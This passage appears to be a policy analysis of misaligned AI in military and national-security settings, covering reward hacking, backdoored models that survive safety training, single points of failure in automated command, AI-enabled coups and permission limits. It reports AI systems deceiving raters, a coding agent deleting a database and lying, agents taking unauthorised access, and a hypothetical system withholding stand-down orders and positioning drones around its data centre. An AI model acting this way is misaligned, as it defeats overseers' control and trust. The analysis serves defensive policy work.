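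CNAS imagines a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. This could happen if developers trained a drone to recognise enemy trucks using photographs in which every enemy truck had camouflage netting and no civilian truck did. The drone could learn to look for netting, and it would still pass any test that used similar photographs. If farmers in a war then covered their own trucks with netting to hide them from air attack, the drone could mistake those trucks for enemy ones.

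If the drone detects 60% of netting, it will target about 60 of every 100 netted farm trucks. An upgrade that raises detection to 95% will make it target about 95. Its score on the original test will also rise, so the developers will see only an improvement. If the drone had learned the right objective but had poor vision, the upgrade would have reduced its mistakes. This contrast is one of three reasons CNAS gives for treating misalignment separately from unreliability. The other two are that misalignment can stay invisible during development and that its errors are more likely to compound.

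The example of a drone that confuses netting with the enemy is hypothetical, and such a drone isn't seeking influence, but similar failures have occurred in experiments. CNAS describes a robotic arm that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the people rating it thought it had grasped the object. Similarly, an AI system that designs weapons may find designs that exploit a simulator's mistakes if its reward depends on simulated performance. Even a simple search that picks the best of 10,000 simulated designs will tend to pick ones the simulator overrates, so someone has to build and test the chosen design.

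Testing the AI itself has limits too. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. CNAS also cites Anthropic's experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave when given a particular trigger. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the behaviour. CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely to surface in war, because conflict produces situations unlike those in training and an enemy will deliberately create more of them.

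Its recommendations on testing follow from these weaknesses. Agencies should:

- build test environments that closely imitate real national security systems, much as the military already does for cyber operations;
- run exercises that assume the model is working against its operators, in which people get the model's affordances and try to cause harm without being caught;
- buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another;
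- use outside evaluators, and develop ways to verify how a model was trained without exposing the developer's trade secrets.

CNAS also warns agencies against rejecting a model solely because its written reasoning reveals bad intentions. Developers might respond by training the model to hide such reasoning, which would make testing harder. This advice is sound only if the agency investigates the reasoning it finds, since deploying the model anyway would be reckless.

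The exercise that assumes a hostile model suits weapons research best, because it tests the laboratory's review as well as the AI. If experts secretly planted 20 flaws in designs and reviewers found 17, the laboratory would know that its reviewers can miss flaws planted by a capable insider. Reviewers could miss a larger share of the flaws planted by a very capable AI, since it might think of flaws that the experts would not. Buying models from two developers would reduce the risk of relying on one shared model on Venado, provided the two models did not make the same mistakes.

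### Factories, materials and live trials

The usual objection to all these routes is that ideas are only a small part of making a weapon. Obtaining materials, building factories and running tests all take time, which gives people a chance to notice a problem. Williams himself writes that developing a thermonuclear warhead takes years. Anthropic leaves nuclear weapons out of its analysis of individuals and small groups, partly because a lack of materials limits these actors more than a lack of knowledge.

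Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, two for design and eight for everything else. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the programme still takes 8.2 years, so most of the chances to inspect the weapon remain. However, Anthropic's point about materials is less reassuring here, because a government laboratory already has them.

Robotics could shorten the other eight years. The Genesis order calls for AI-directed manufacturing, and Sandia's partners printed the 11-foot body of Aires Tide in less than six days. If automation also halved the time for production and trials, the programme would still take 4.2 years. The larger change would be to inspection, because robots would replace workers who might have noticed something odd, and an AI system that steers an experiment also influences what its operators see. Nothing at the laboratories comes close to the AI-run robot factories in *AI 2027*.

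The objection is weakest for weapons whose abilities come mainly from software. A military may only have to send its drones an update to make them recognise new targets or fly in larger groups, and that update could reach thousands of existing drones overnight. Cyberweapons need no factory, and in July OpenAI's agents showed that AI can break into real companies' systems.

Physical delay therefore protects well against a misaligned system trying to develop a new warhead, but poorly against one that writes code for existing weapons. A military could restore some of the delay by sending each update to a few drones first and flying them in conditions that the developers did not choose. This might delay each update by a few weeks in peacetime, but commanders may not want to wait during a war.

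## Automated forces under a single command

A software update can spread one flaw through thousands of drones, and a corrupt order can spread just as fast if every drone obeys it. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that one person or machine could control a decisive share of a country's forces if AI systems replace the officers and soldiers who could refuse such an order. No army is close to this today, so the argument depends on how armies work and on the precedent of nuclear weapons rather than on any incident.

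### How orders travel through an army

Torges describes an army as a network of nodes, each a person or machine that turns the orders it receives into more detailed ones. For example, a general orders the army to take and hold an island. Officers further down turn this into instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and attack particular targets. Tens of thousands of people can act together because each node accepts the authority of those above it.

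That acceptance has limits. A unit may question an order that doesn't fit what it sees on the ground, an officer may delay a reckless one, and soldiers may refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful" (obviously illegal). This protection is unreliable, since soldiers have often carried out atrocities on command. But anyone who wants to misuse an army must win over many people without knowing which of them will refuse.

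Automation removes this protection one layer at a time. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the pilot of a crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) recounts how test pilots have already worked with such aircraft. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and plans each manoeuvre and attack for a swarm. Other AI systems could coordinate the lead drones, with further systems coordinating those. In the extreme case, one human remains at the top, and the network below carries out every order it accepts as genuine.

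The risk rises well before that point. According to Torges, it depends on how many nodes together control a decisive share of the force, because five nodes are easier to corrupt than a thousand. An army with many soldiers could therefore still be vulnerable if a few machines controlled its most powerful weapons.

### Why armies would build such a force

This concentration of control could arise without anyone intending it. Torges expects it to emerge as armies look for more capability at lower cost, and a country whose rival automates may feel forced to do the same. Machines don't tire or freeze in combat. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that they help commanders decide faster and can keep working when communications fail. A remotely piloted drone is little use once an enemy jams its link to the pilot, so a commander has a good reason to let it choose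 targets itself. But current AI is most fragile in these conditions, when no human is available to step in.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the most dramatic change from drone swarms will be in command and control, because swarms can coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that people may lose influence through small changes in how they frame and speed up decisions, without handing over control at any single moment.

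Most of these pressures favour autonomy rather than central control. An army could automate every drone and still divide them among a hundred separate commands. Dividing them would lose some of the benefit, because connected forces share information and a single model for all of them is cheaper to maintain. Governments therefore have more choice about how far to integrate their forces than about whether to automate them.

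### Three ways to seize the force

Torges identifies three kinds of actor that could exploit concentrated control. An outside enemy could hack the nodes that direct much of the force. The few people left in the chain of command could use their positions to stage a coup. An AI system serving as one of the nodes could be misaligned.

A misaligned system could take control of automated forces using the authority its commanders had already given it. Suppose a general tells an AI system to defend a coastline for a month, and the system turns this order into ten thousand separate movements. It could station some drones near the capital and others around the data centre it runs on, and give a plausible military reason for each. The general's map would show a well-defended coast. If the general later ordered every drone to stand down, the system could withhold the order from them.

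Torges puts catastrophic mistakes by AI systems under the same heading as misalignment, though military exercises are more likely to expose the mistakes.

### What nuclear forces do

Nuclear-armed states have long had to manage overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets the American standard that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice.

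| Safeguard | In nuclear forces | In an automated force |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command: the force acts only on genuine orders | Coded locks on weapons, authenticated launch messages | Digital signatures on orders, well-protected networks |
| Containment: one corrupted node can't take the whole force | Weapons spread across submarines, silos and bombers, with each crew controlling only part of the arsenal | Limits on how many drones one system can direct, different software in different units |
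| Soundness of command: someone checks the orders given at the top | Two-person rules, officers' duty to refuse illegal orders | Approval by several officials, systems that refuse unlawful orders |

The coded locks date from the early 1960s, when the United States was stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. After a critical report from a congressional committee, President Kennedy halted the spread of these weapons, and Sandia rushed to develop the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

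For drones, the equivalent is a digital signature that shows who issued an order. It would stop an outsider from forging orders but would give much less protection against a misaligned AI system that is already in the chain of command and has a valid key. An army could reduce this risk by having a human sign the limits of each mission, such as its area, duration and types of target. Each drone would then reject any order that went beyond those limits, even one from its lead system. In the coastal example, the drones would reject an order to fly to the capital, though the lead system could still misuse them along the coast. The check would also fail if the misaligned system had written the software that performs it.

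### Ten commands and one shared fault

The case for containment is partly arithmetic. Suppose one AI system directs the whole force and has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted. The chance of losing the whole force is then 1%. Now suppose ten systems each direct a tenth of the force, each has an independent 1% chance of corruption, and at least six must fail before the country loses control. The chance of that is

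P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of ten. It comes to about 2 in 10 billion.

If all ten systems run the same model and the danger is a fault in that model, they fail together and the risk of losing the force returns to 1%. This is the same common-mode failure described earlier for readers of slanted briefings. Even a small shared risk can make up almost all of the total. If each system has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself and there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that corrupts all ten, the chance of losing the force is about 0.1%, some five million times higher than with fully independent systems.

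Ten independent systems may also be unrealistic, because few companies can build the most capable models. If three independent models each ran a third of the force, and disaster required two of them to fail, the risk would be about 0.03%. That is far higher than 2 in 10 billion, but less than a thirtieth of the risk of relying on one model. An army would also need separate update channels and separate key holders, because an attacker who controlled a shared update channel could corrupt three models as easily as one.

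A shared model can also make people worse at supervising it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of varied judgement when members of a command rely on the same models.

The result depends on the assumption that six systems must fail. If two corrupted systems were enough, the risk would be about 0.4%. If one were enough, the risk would be 9.6%, because any of the ten could fail, and dividing the force would have increased the danger. One corrupted system may sometimes be enough. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Containment therefore works only if the uncorrupted commands can recognise an attack from their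 own side and have the authority and means to resist it.

### Why leaders resist a check on themselves

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity of command and containment because both protect their control. A signature prevents others from giving orders in the commander's name, and containment limits what an intruder can take. Soundness of command, by contrast, restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it.

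The case of the coded locks suggests that even the popular safeguards can meet resistance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. The locks were originally called "prescribed action links", and officials replaced "prescribed" with "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to the military. Commanders may object to any safeguard that could delay a genuine order, no matter whom it protects.

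Nuclear forces are a good model for keeping out intruders but not for restraining a leader. Wellerstein (2020) found that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a single head of state. Two-person rules bind the crews who launch the weapons, but an American president can give the order without anyone else's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) examines how fragile the norms around this power are.

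Requiring any two of three officials to approve an order stops any one of them from acting alone, and it can be more dependable than giving one official sole authority. Leaders often defend sole authority by arguing that a second approver might be unreachable. If each official is out of contact 5% of the time, an order that needs one particular official fails 5% of the time, and one that needs two particular officials fails almost 10% of the time. An order that any two of three can approve fails only 0.7% of the time. Reaching two people does take longer, which is a serious objection when a missile is ten minutes away but hardly matters for an order to send drones into the capital.

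### Coups with obedient machines

Forethought focuses mainly on people who would use AI to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and until now anyone staging a coup has needed soldiers to cooperate. Forethought lists three ways advanced AI could change this.

- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. For example, a military under pressure might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
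- They could have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive might have internal AI systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, and the company might later supply those successors to the military.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They might use it to take over military systems that other people had built.

These scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts, and most also assume that armies have widely deployed it. In one scenario, which requires no armed robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often depend on such impressions, because officers who think resistance is hopeless tend not to resist.

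All of this is misuse, which better alignment with the operator would not prevent. But misalignment could still affect the outcome of a coup. Forethought notes that someone attempting a coup might unknowingly rely on a deceptively misaligned system, which could help the coup succeed and then take power for itself.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that auditors examine models' internal workings and training data for secret loyalties. The experiments by Lamerton and Roger support checking the training data. But an audit at the time of purchase may come too late, because if the AI systems that helped build the model already had a secret loyalty, they could have prepared it to pass.

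### Should a weapon refuse an unlawful order?

One proposal, law-following AI, would have AI systems refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers can. Forethought suggests training the systems to obey the law and to refuse to take part in coups or illegal cyberattacks. Developers would put these rules in their models' written specifications and in government contracts. Forethought wrote in 2025 that existing military AI systems were designed only to follow instructions and left legal compliance to their human operators.

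Under the proposal, a drone could refuse to help a usurper surround the parliament, but a misaligned system could use the same discretion to refuse an order to stand down, claiming that the order was illegal. A capable model could argue its case well, and officers might struggle to tell whether its refusal was principled.

One way to reduce the conflict is to let systems refuse to use force but never refuse to stop, return to base or shut down. A misaligned system could then abuse its discretion only by doing nothing. Inaction could still be disastrous if the system controlled a country's air defences during an attack, so refusals would need to be reported immediately to people who could overrule them. Those people should not all answer to the officer who gave the order, because if that officer were a usurper, he or she could have the refusal overruled. Forethought suggests that orders to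 military AI might need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto.

Torges would limit refusals to narrow grounds such as legality, which would help reduce false refusals. If a force issues 10,000 lawful orders a day and its systems wrongly refuse 1% of them, officers will face 100 false refusals a day and will probably learn to override refusals without reading them. A rule that covered only the most obvious crimes would produce fewer false refusals, but a careful usurper might avoid triggering it.

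The law can also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities may each claim that the other is acting illegally and a weapon may lack the information to judge. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to write a legal justification that persuades the military's systems. A justification that would convince only some of a thousand soldiers could convince nearly all of a thousand copies of one model at once. The common-mode failure that threatens containment therefore also threatens the refusal of illegal orders.

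Nobody has shown that such a system would be reliable in war. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* raises the question of how to verify that an autonomous command system's judgement stays consistent with laws and norms, including under stress or deliberate interference. Until someone can verify this, human approval of important orders is the safer check, since it doesn't require trusting the AI's own view of the law.

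### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is bringing its drone programmes closer together. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" towards autonomous and robotic forces (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each military service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

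The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin limited operations and says the Pentagon will nominate a commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

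The plan doesn't show that the Pentagon is building the single node that Torges warns about, although the name suggests one. The memo's stated mission is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A headquarters can do this without directing every drone in battle, and a four-star general with a large human staff is very different from one person in command of a fully automated network.

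The more immediate risk is a shared vulnerability. If one organisation chooses the software for drones in every service, regional commanders could all lose their drones to the same fault, even if each controls their own. The command could also reduce this risk, because a single buyer can more easily require different models for different units and a common standard for signing orders. The milestones that Vincent reports cover careers in robotics, legal powers, guidance to the forces and the choice of commander, but not limits on how much of the force one system may direct.

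### Would leaders hand over nuclear decisions?

Many people doubt that AI will ever control the most destructive weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch, because leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives and voters would punish any who tried. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share that decision. China, for instance, reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American law also calls for a human in the loop.

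Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago, whereas AI helped American forces find moving targets in Iran. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Militaries also have no data from an actual nuclear war to train a model on, and an enemy might manipulate the model's inputs to cause errors.

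*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) makes a broader objection that also applies to conventional command. It argues that more data and computing power would not produce a machine commander, because war requires abductive reasoning (forming the best explanation from incomplete evidence), whereas machine learning generalises from past examples. This was a reasonable criticism of the narrow systems of the time, but it is weaker against models that can work through unfamiliar problems. The joint attack by OpenAI's agents shows that they can plan and coordinate in a new situation, although it rested on a mistaken theory about their grader, which is a reason not to put such systems in command.

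The sceptics are probably right that leaders will keep the formal power to launch nuclear weapons. But leaders have shared that power in the past when they feared a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans under Kennedy, recalled that many people could in effect have launched weapons without the President. The Soviet Union built a system to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders, though accounts differ on how automatic it was. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might again see a case for automation.

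However, Torges's argument mainly concerns conventional forces, where most of the sceptics' reasons don't apply because speed matters, targets move and armies are already automating. Leaders who refuse to delegate a nuclear launch because they want control could, for the same reason, want soldiers who never refuse orders. AI Frontiers itself writes that China's leaders want machines that follow the orders of the same person who controls the nuclear weapons. This arrangement lowers the risk of an AI system acting alone but raises the risk from whoever holds or captures that person's position.

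AI could also influence a nuclear decision without having the authority to make it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, was more worried about the systems around those procedures, such as sensors, intelligence tools and language models that help write assessments. An error in one could spread to others, and a president might not know that AI had shaped a briefing.

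Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Petrov had only one alert to consider and knew that the system was new. An officer today could face dozens of alerts at once, all with high stated confidence. AI Frontiers estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could also cut the time leaders have to decide from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to under ten.

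Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule would take little effort to introduce, and a president would know which claims to question. But it would be hard to apply to a report that several offices had already rewritten, or that one analyst had reformatted, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

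## Proposals to limit what deployed AI systems can reach and do

Shanahan's disclosure rule would help a president judge a briefing, but it would not limit what the AI system behind the briefing can read, change or send. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets out a method for choosing such limits, meant for officials who have to decide before anyone can prove that a model is aligned.

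### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

The *Playbook* begins by separating minor failures from catastrophes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They ranked these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. This gave them three degrees:

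- a deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it easily;
- bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost;
- strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

A deviation becomes a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and the other four are strict. In one bounded scenario, a military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and AI-directed forces on both sides escalate. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $5.5 trillion, the midpoint of two published estimates for a conflict over Taiwan.

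Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so their two scales contain one measurement. This is a problem when persistence and severity differ. For example, a misaligned adviser might influence a ministry for decades without causing damage an economist could count. They leave human disempowerment for later research. Their degrees are more useful for deciding how strongly to respond to an incident than for recognising slow influence over a state.

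### Why the limits come from outside the model

Stix and colleagues argue that officials can't yet base safeguards on a model's abilities and propensities, because researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up and what level is dangerous. For example, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research at the point where a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind set one at the point where a model could substantially speed up AI progress. Several modest abilities could also be dangerous together.

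Stix and colleagues instead recommend controlling an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the task together with the place where the system performs it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a very different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. An institution should ask:

- about the context, whether a malfunction could cause severe harm or spread before people can react, which other systems would fail too, and whether the remaining risk is a reason not to use the system at all;
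- about each affordance, whether the task needs it, and what else the system could do with it;
- about each permission, what is the least the task requires, and how much human oversight would be lost by granting it.

The institution should also ask, for every affordance and permission, whether the system could persuade people to grant it more. The institution should repeat this assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, such as when a more capable model replaces the old one. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses regardless of the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons.

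Limiting what an AI system can reach and do can prevent harm whatever the cause of a failure. An assistant that cannot send messages cannot email a war plan to the wrong person, whether it is misaligned or has misread an instruction. The limits protect less well against misuse, because whoever controls the settings can lift them. They also work only if systems cannot get around them. In July, OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and Stix and colleagues accept that future systems may find ways around the restrictions.

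### Working back from a model's mistakes

An institution deciding what an AI system may do could have hundreds of permissions to consider. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests starting with the mistakes a model makes in tests that resemble its job.

In one example, an intelligence agency's assistant receives handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should suggest markings for a person to confirm and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. In the wrong answers, it either marks the lines itself without telling the analyst or includes them in the summary unmarked.

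Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might have. The assistant does not need two of them, writing new markings into the notes and summarising unmarked lines, to give the correct answer. Removing these two permissions prevents the wrong answers but still allows the correct one.

An agency can use this method today with few resources, but it finds only the problems that appear in testing. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognise tests, and a misaligned model that answered every question correctly would leave no mistakes to work back from. An agency should therefore also consider the worst thing each permission would allow, even if the model has never done it. In this example, the assistant could still write a slanted summary of the properly marked lines.

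### A planning assistant on a military staff

In an invented example, a headquarters has to supply and defend a garrison on an island. Its AI assistant reads reports, compares supply routes and drafts plans, and officers decide which plan to use. The technicians who installed the assistant gave it broad access because that was quickest. A review based on the *Playbook* might produce this table.

| What the assistant can do | Does the task need it? | Limit | What else fails if it goes wrong |
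|---|---|---|---|
| Read intelligence and supply reports | Yes | Only reports on this operation | Every plan repeats the same misreading |
| Read officers' email | No | Remove; officers copy in what matters | Secrets leak into documents with more readers |
| Write draft plans | Yes | Separate folder; an officer must adopt a draft | The commander chooses among bad plans |
| Change the supply database | No | Remove; staff enter corrections | Medical and air-defence planners use false figures |
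| Run simulations | Yes | On a computer with no outside connection | Fuel estimates are wrong in every plan |
| Send questions to other headquarters | Sometimes | An officer approves each message | Another headquarters acts on a misleading question |
| Send orders to units | No | Remove; officers send orders | Ships move before anyone has checked the plan |
| Delete its activity logs | No | Remove; another office keeps the logs | Investigators cannot find the cause |

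Stix and colleagues do a similar exercise for an assistant that manages email. They remove its internet access and its permission to delete messages, and they suggest letting it see when the user is busy but not the details of appointments.

Access to the supply database is the most dangerous permission that the task doesn't require. An officer may notice if the assistant overstates the ammunition at one depot in a draft plan, but if it enters the false number in the database, planners who have never used the assistant will rely on that number.

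The table does not cover dependence on AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazardous conditions, one of which is a deployment that people can't safely shut down because too much depends on it. If staff planned supply runs by hand one day a month, much like a ministry's drill without AI, they could still shut the system down safely.

### What the limits cost

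If the assistant drafts 60 questions a day for other headquarters and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, checking takes three hours of the officer's day. The delay may matter more than the officer's time. Suppose the officer checks messages every two hours and a plan needs four questions answered in sequence. The first question waits an hour on average. If replies come back within minutes, each of the other three is ready soon after a check and waits nearly two hours for the next one, so the plan takes about seven hours longer.

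The headquarters could recover much of this time by approving some types of messages in advance. If 50 of the 60 messages are requests for weather or fuel levels, the assistant could send them on a fixed form with no free text. The officer would then have ten messages to read, which would take half an hour. A fixed form also leaves little room for persuasion or for hidden messages to other copies of the model.

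Some of the usefulness lost to these limits is harder to recover. An assistant that can't read email might plan to unload ships at a pier that an engineer has reported as damaged in an email. Officers have to notice that the assistant lacks this information and supply it. Stix and colleagues concede that the limits they propose make systems less useful.

### Four recommendations for military decision support

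The planning assistant would fall outside the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, which covers weapons but not software that recommends how to use them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes four recommendations for such software, based on concerns about enemy tampering, misalignment, and institutions that rely too heavily on the system. In its modest examples of misalignment, a system might learn to favor low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or play down civilian casualties because its operators would rather not hear about them.

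| Recommendation | What it involves | Help against error | Help against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A named person responsible for each engagement, human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, logs and legal review | Strong | Some, mainly from the logs |
| Research on reliability and security | Realistic tests, protection against tampering, tools to detect and control misaligned behaviour | Strong | Strongest of the four, if the research succeeds |
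| Acquisition standards | Buying systems that resist manipulation, follow commanders' intent and show their reasoning faithfully | Strong | Limited by what tests can detect |
| Training | Teaching operators, commanders and technicians how the systems fail | Strong | Weak |

The ratings in the last two columns depend on what each measure lets people see. A reviewer with a recent photograph can discover that a supposed barracks is a school. A system's habit of favouring certain targets, like the slant in the minister's briefings, is visible only to someone who studies many logged recommendations together. Naming a responsible officer gives that officer a reason to be careful but no better information.

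Reviewing every target at each stage would also take a lot of work. At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, a six-stage process would need more than 2,000 reviews a day. Officers doing that many might soon approve targets out of habit.

Some evidence suggests that military education helps people use advice sensibly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They did so in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI system made little difference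 to them.

The cadets also got more of the practice questions right (77%, against 52% for the public), so they may have needed less advice. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training caused the difference. Trusting well-tested systems is sensible protection against error, but it would help a misaligned model that behaves well in tests.

### Seven warning indicators

An agency that limits what an AI system can do still needs to know when the system is misbehaving. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts list indicators, which are things an adversary might do before attacking, such as moving troops. An indication is evidence that one of these things is happening.

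The report proposes seven indicators for AI. The right-hand column applies them to the invented headquarters.

| Indicator | A possible sign in the planning assistant |
|---|---|
| Scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing aligned | Its written reasoning is missing or doesn't fit the plan |
| Manipulation of susceptible people or weak oversight | It saves doubtful messages for the officer who approves fastest |
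| Deception by false statements or omissions | It gives two officers different figures for the same depot |
| Self-preservation | It conceals errors that might lead the staff to withdraw it |
| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | It tries to open files from other operations |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Its plans do well in exercises and badly in unfamiliar conditions |
| Drift in the model or its behaviour | Its accuracy declines slowly over months of use |

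To use the list, the headquarters would decide which records could reveal each sign, have someone outside the planning staff examine them, and agree beforehand how to respond. After one confirmed attempt to open forbidden files, the headquarters might revoke the assistant's permission to send messages. If two signs appeared together, the staff might plan by hand until an investigation had finished.

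Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for AI in general. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

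The levels are hard to apply to a single incident. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. These three indicators, together with the concealment and harm, match much of the description of level 4. Yet they call the incident isolated and quickly contained, and Stix and colleagues count it as only a deviation. An agency could sensibly use both scales, since one describes how worrying the behaviour is and the other how much damage it did.

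Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what today's level is. They warn that loss of control may happen in ways nobody has listed, that systems may already be widely used by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. They therefore consider testing before deployment insufficient and call for continuous monitoring afterward.

### Limits under competition

If a rival headquarters lets its assistant send messages freely and finishes its plans seven hours sooner, the officer who approves messages at the slower headquarters will look like the reason it fell behind. The assistant there can add to the pressure to drop approvals just by accurately reporting how long each one took. A headquarters could at least have people who don't use the assistant decide on its permissions, and have any permission granted in a crisis expire after a week.

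Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken the limits they propose. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Apollo Research argues that even if researchers solved alignment, permanently avoiding disaster would require systems with no unknown faults, which no complex technology has achieved.

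This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make disaster inevitable. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 39% over 50 years. If safeguards improve and the yearly chance falls from 1% by a tenth every year, the total over all future years stays just under 10%. Most malfunctions are harmless. The *Playbook* gives the example of an older language model that explained the word "distribute" when asked about a rare string of characters.

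One proposed response to erosion is to delay the state of vulnerability as long as possible and then rely on many safeguards together, including emergency plans, testing, monitoring and controls on what systems can affect. Competition could weaken these too, though probably not all at the same rate. Commanders are likely to drop approvals first, because they take hours, but have little reason to stop keeping logs, which barely slows a headquarters down.

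### Advice and the need for a second source

Even with every unnecessary permission removed, the planning assistant can write plans, because that is its job, and writing plans is enough for decision sabotage. It might offer the commander three plans that all give AI systems a larger role, and the commander would choose freely among them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that decision support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

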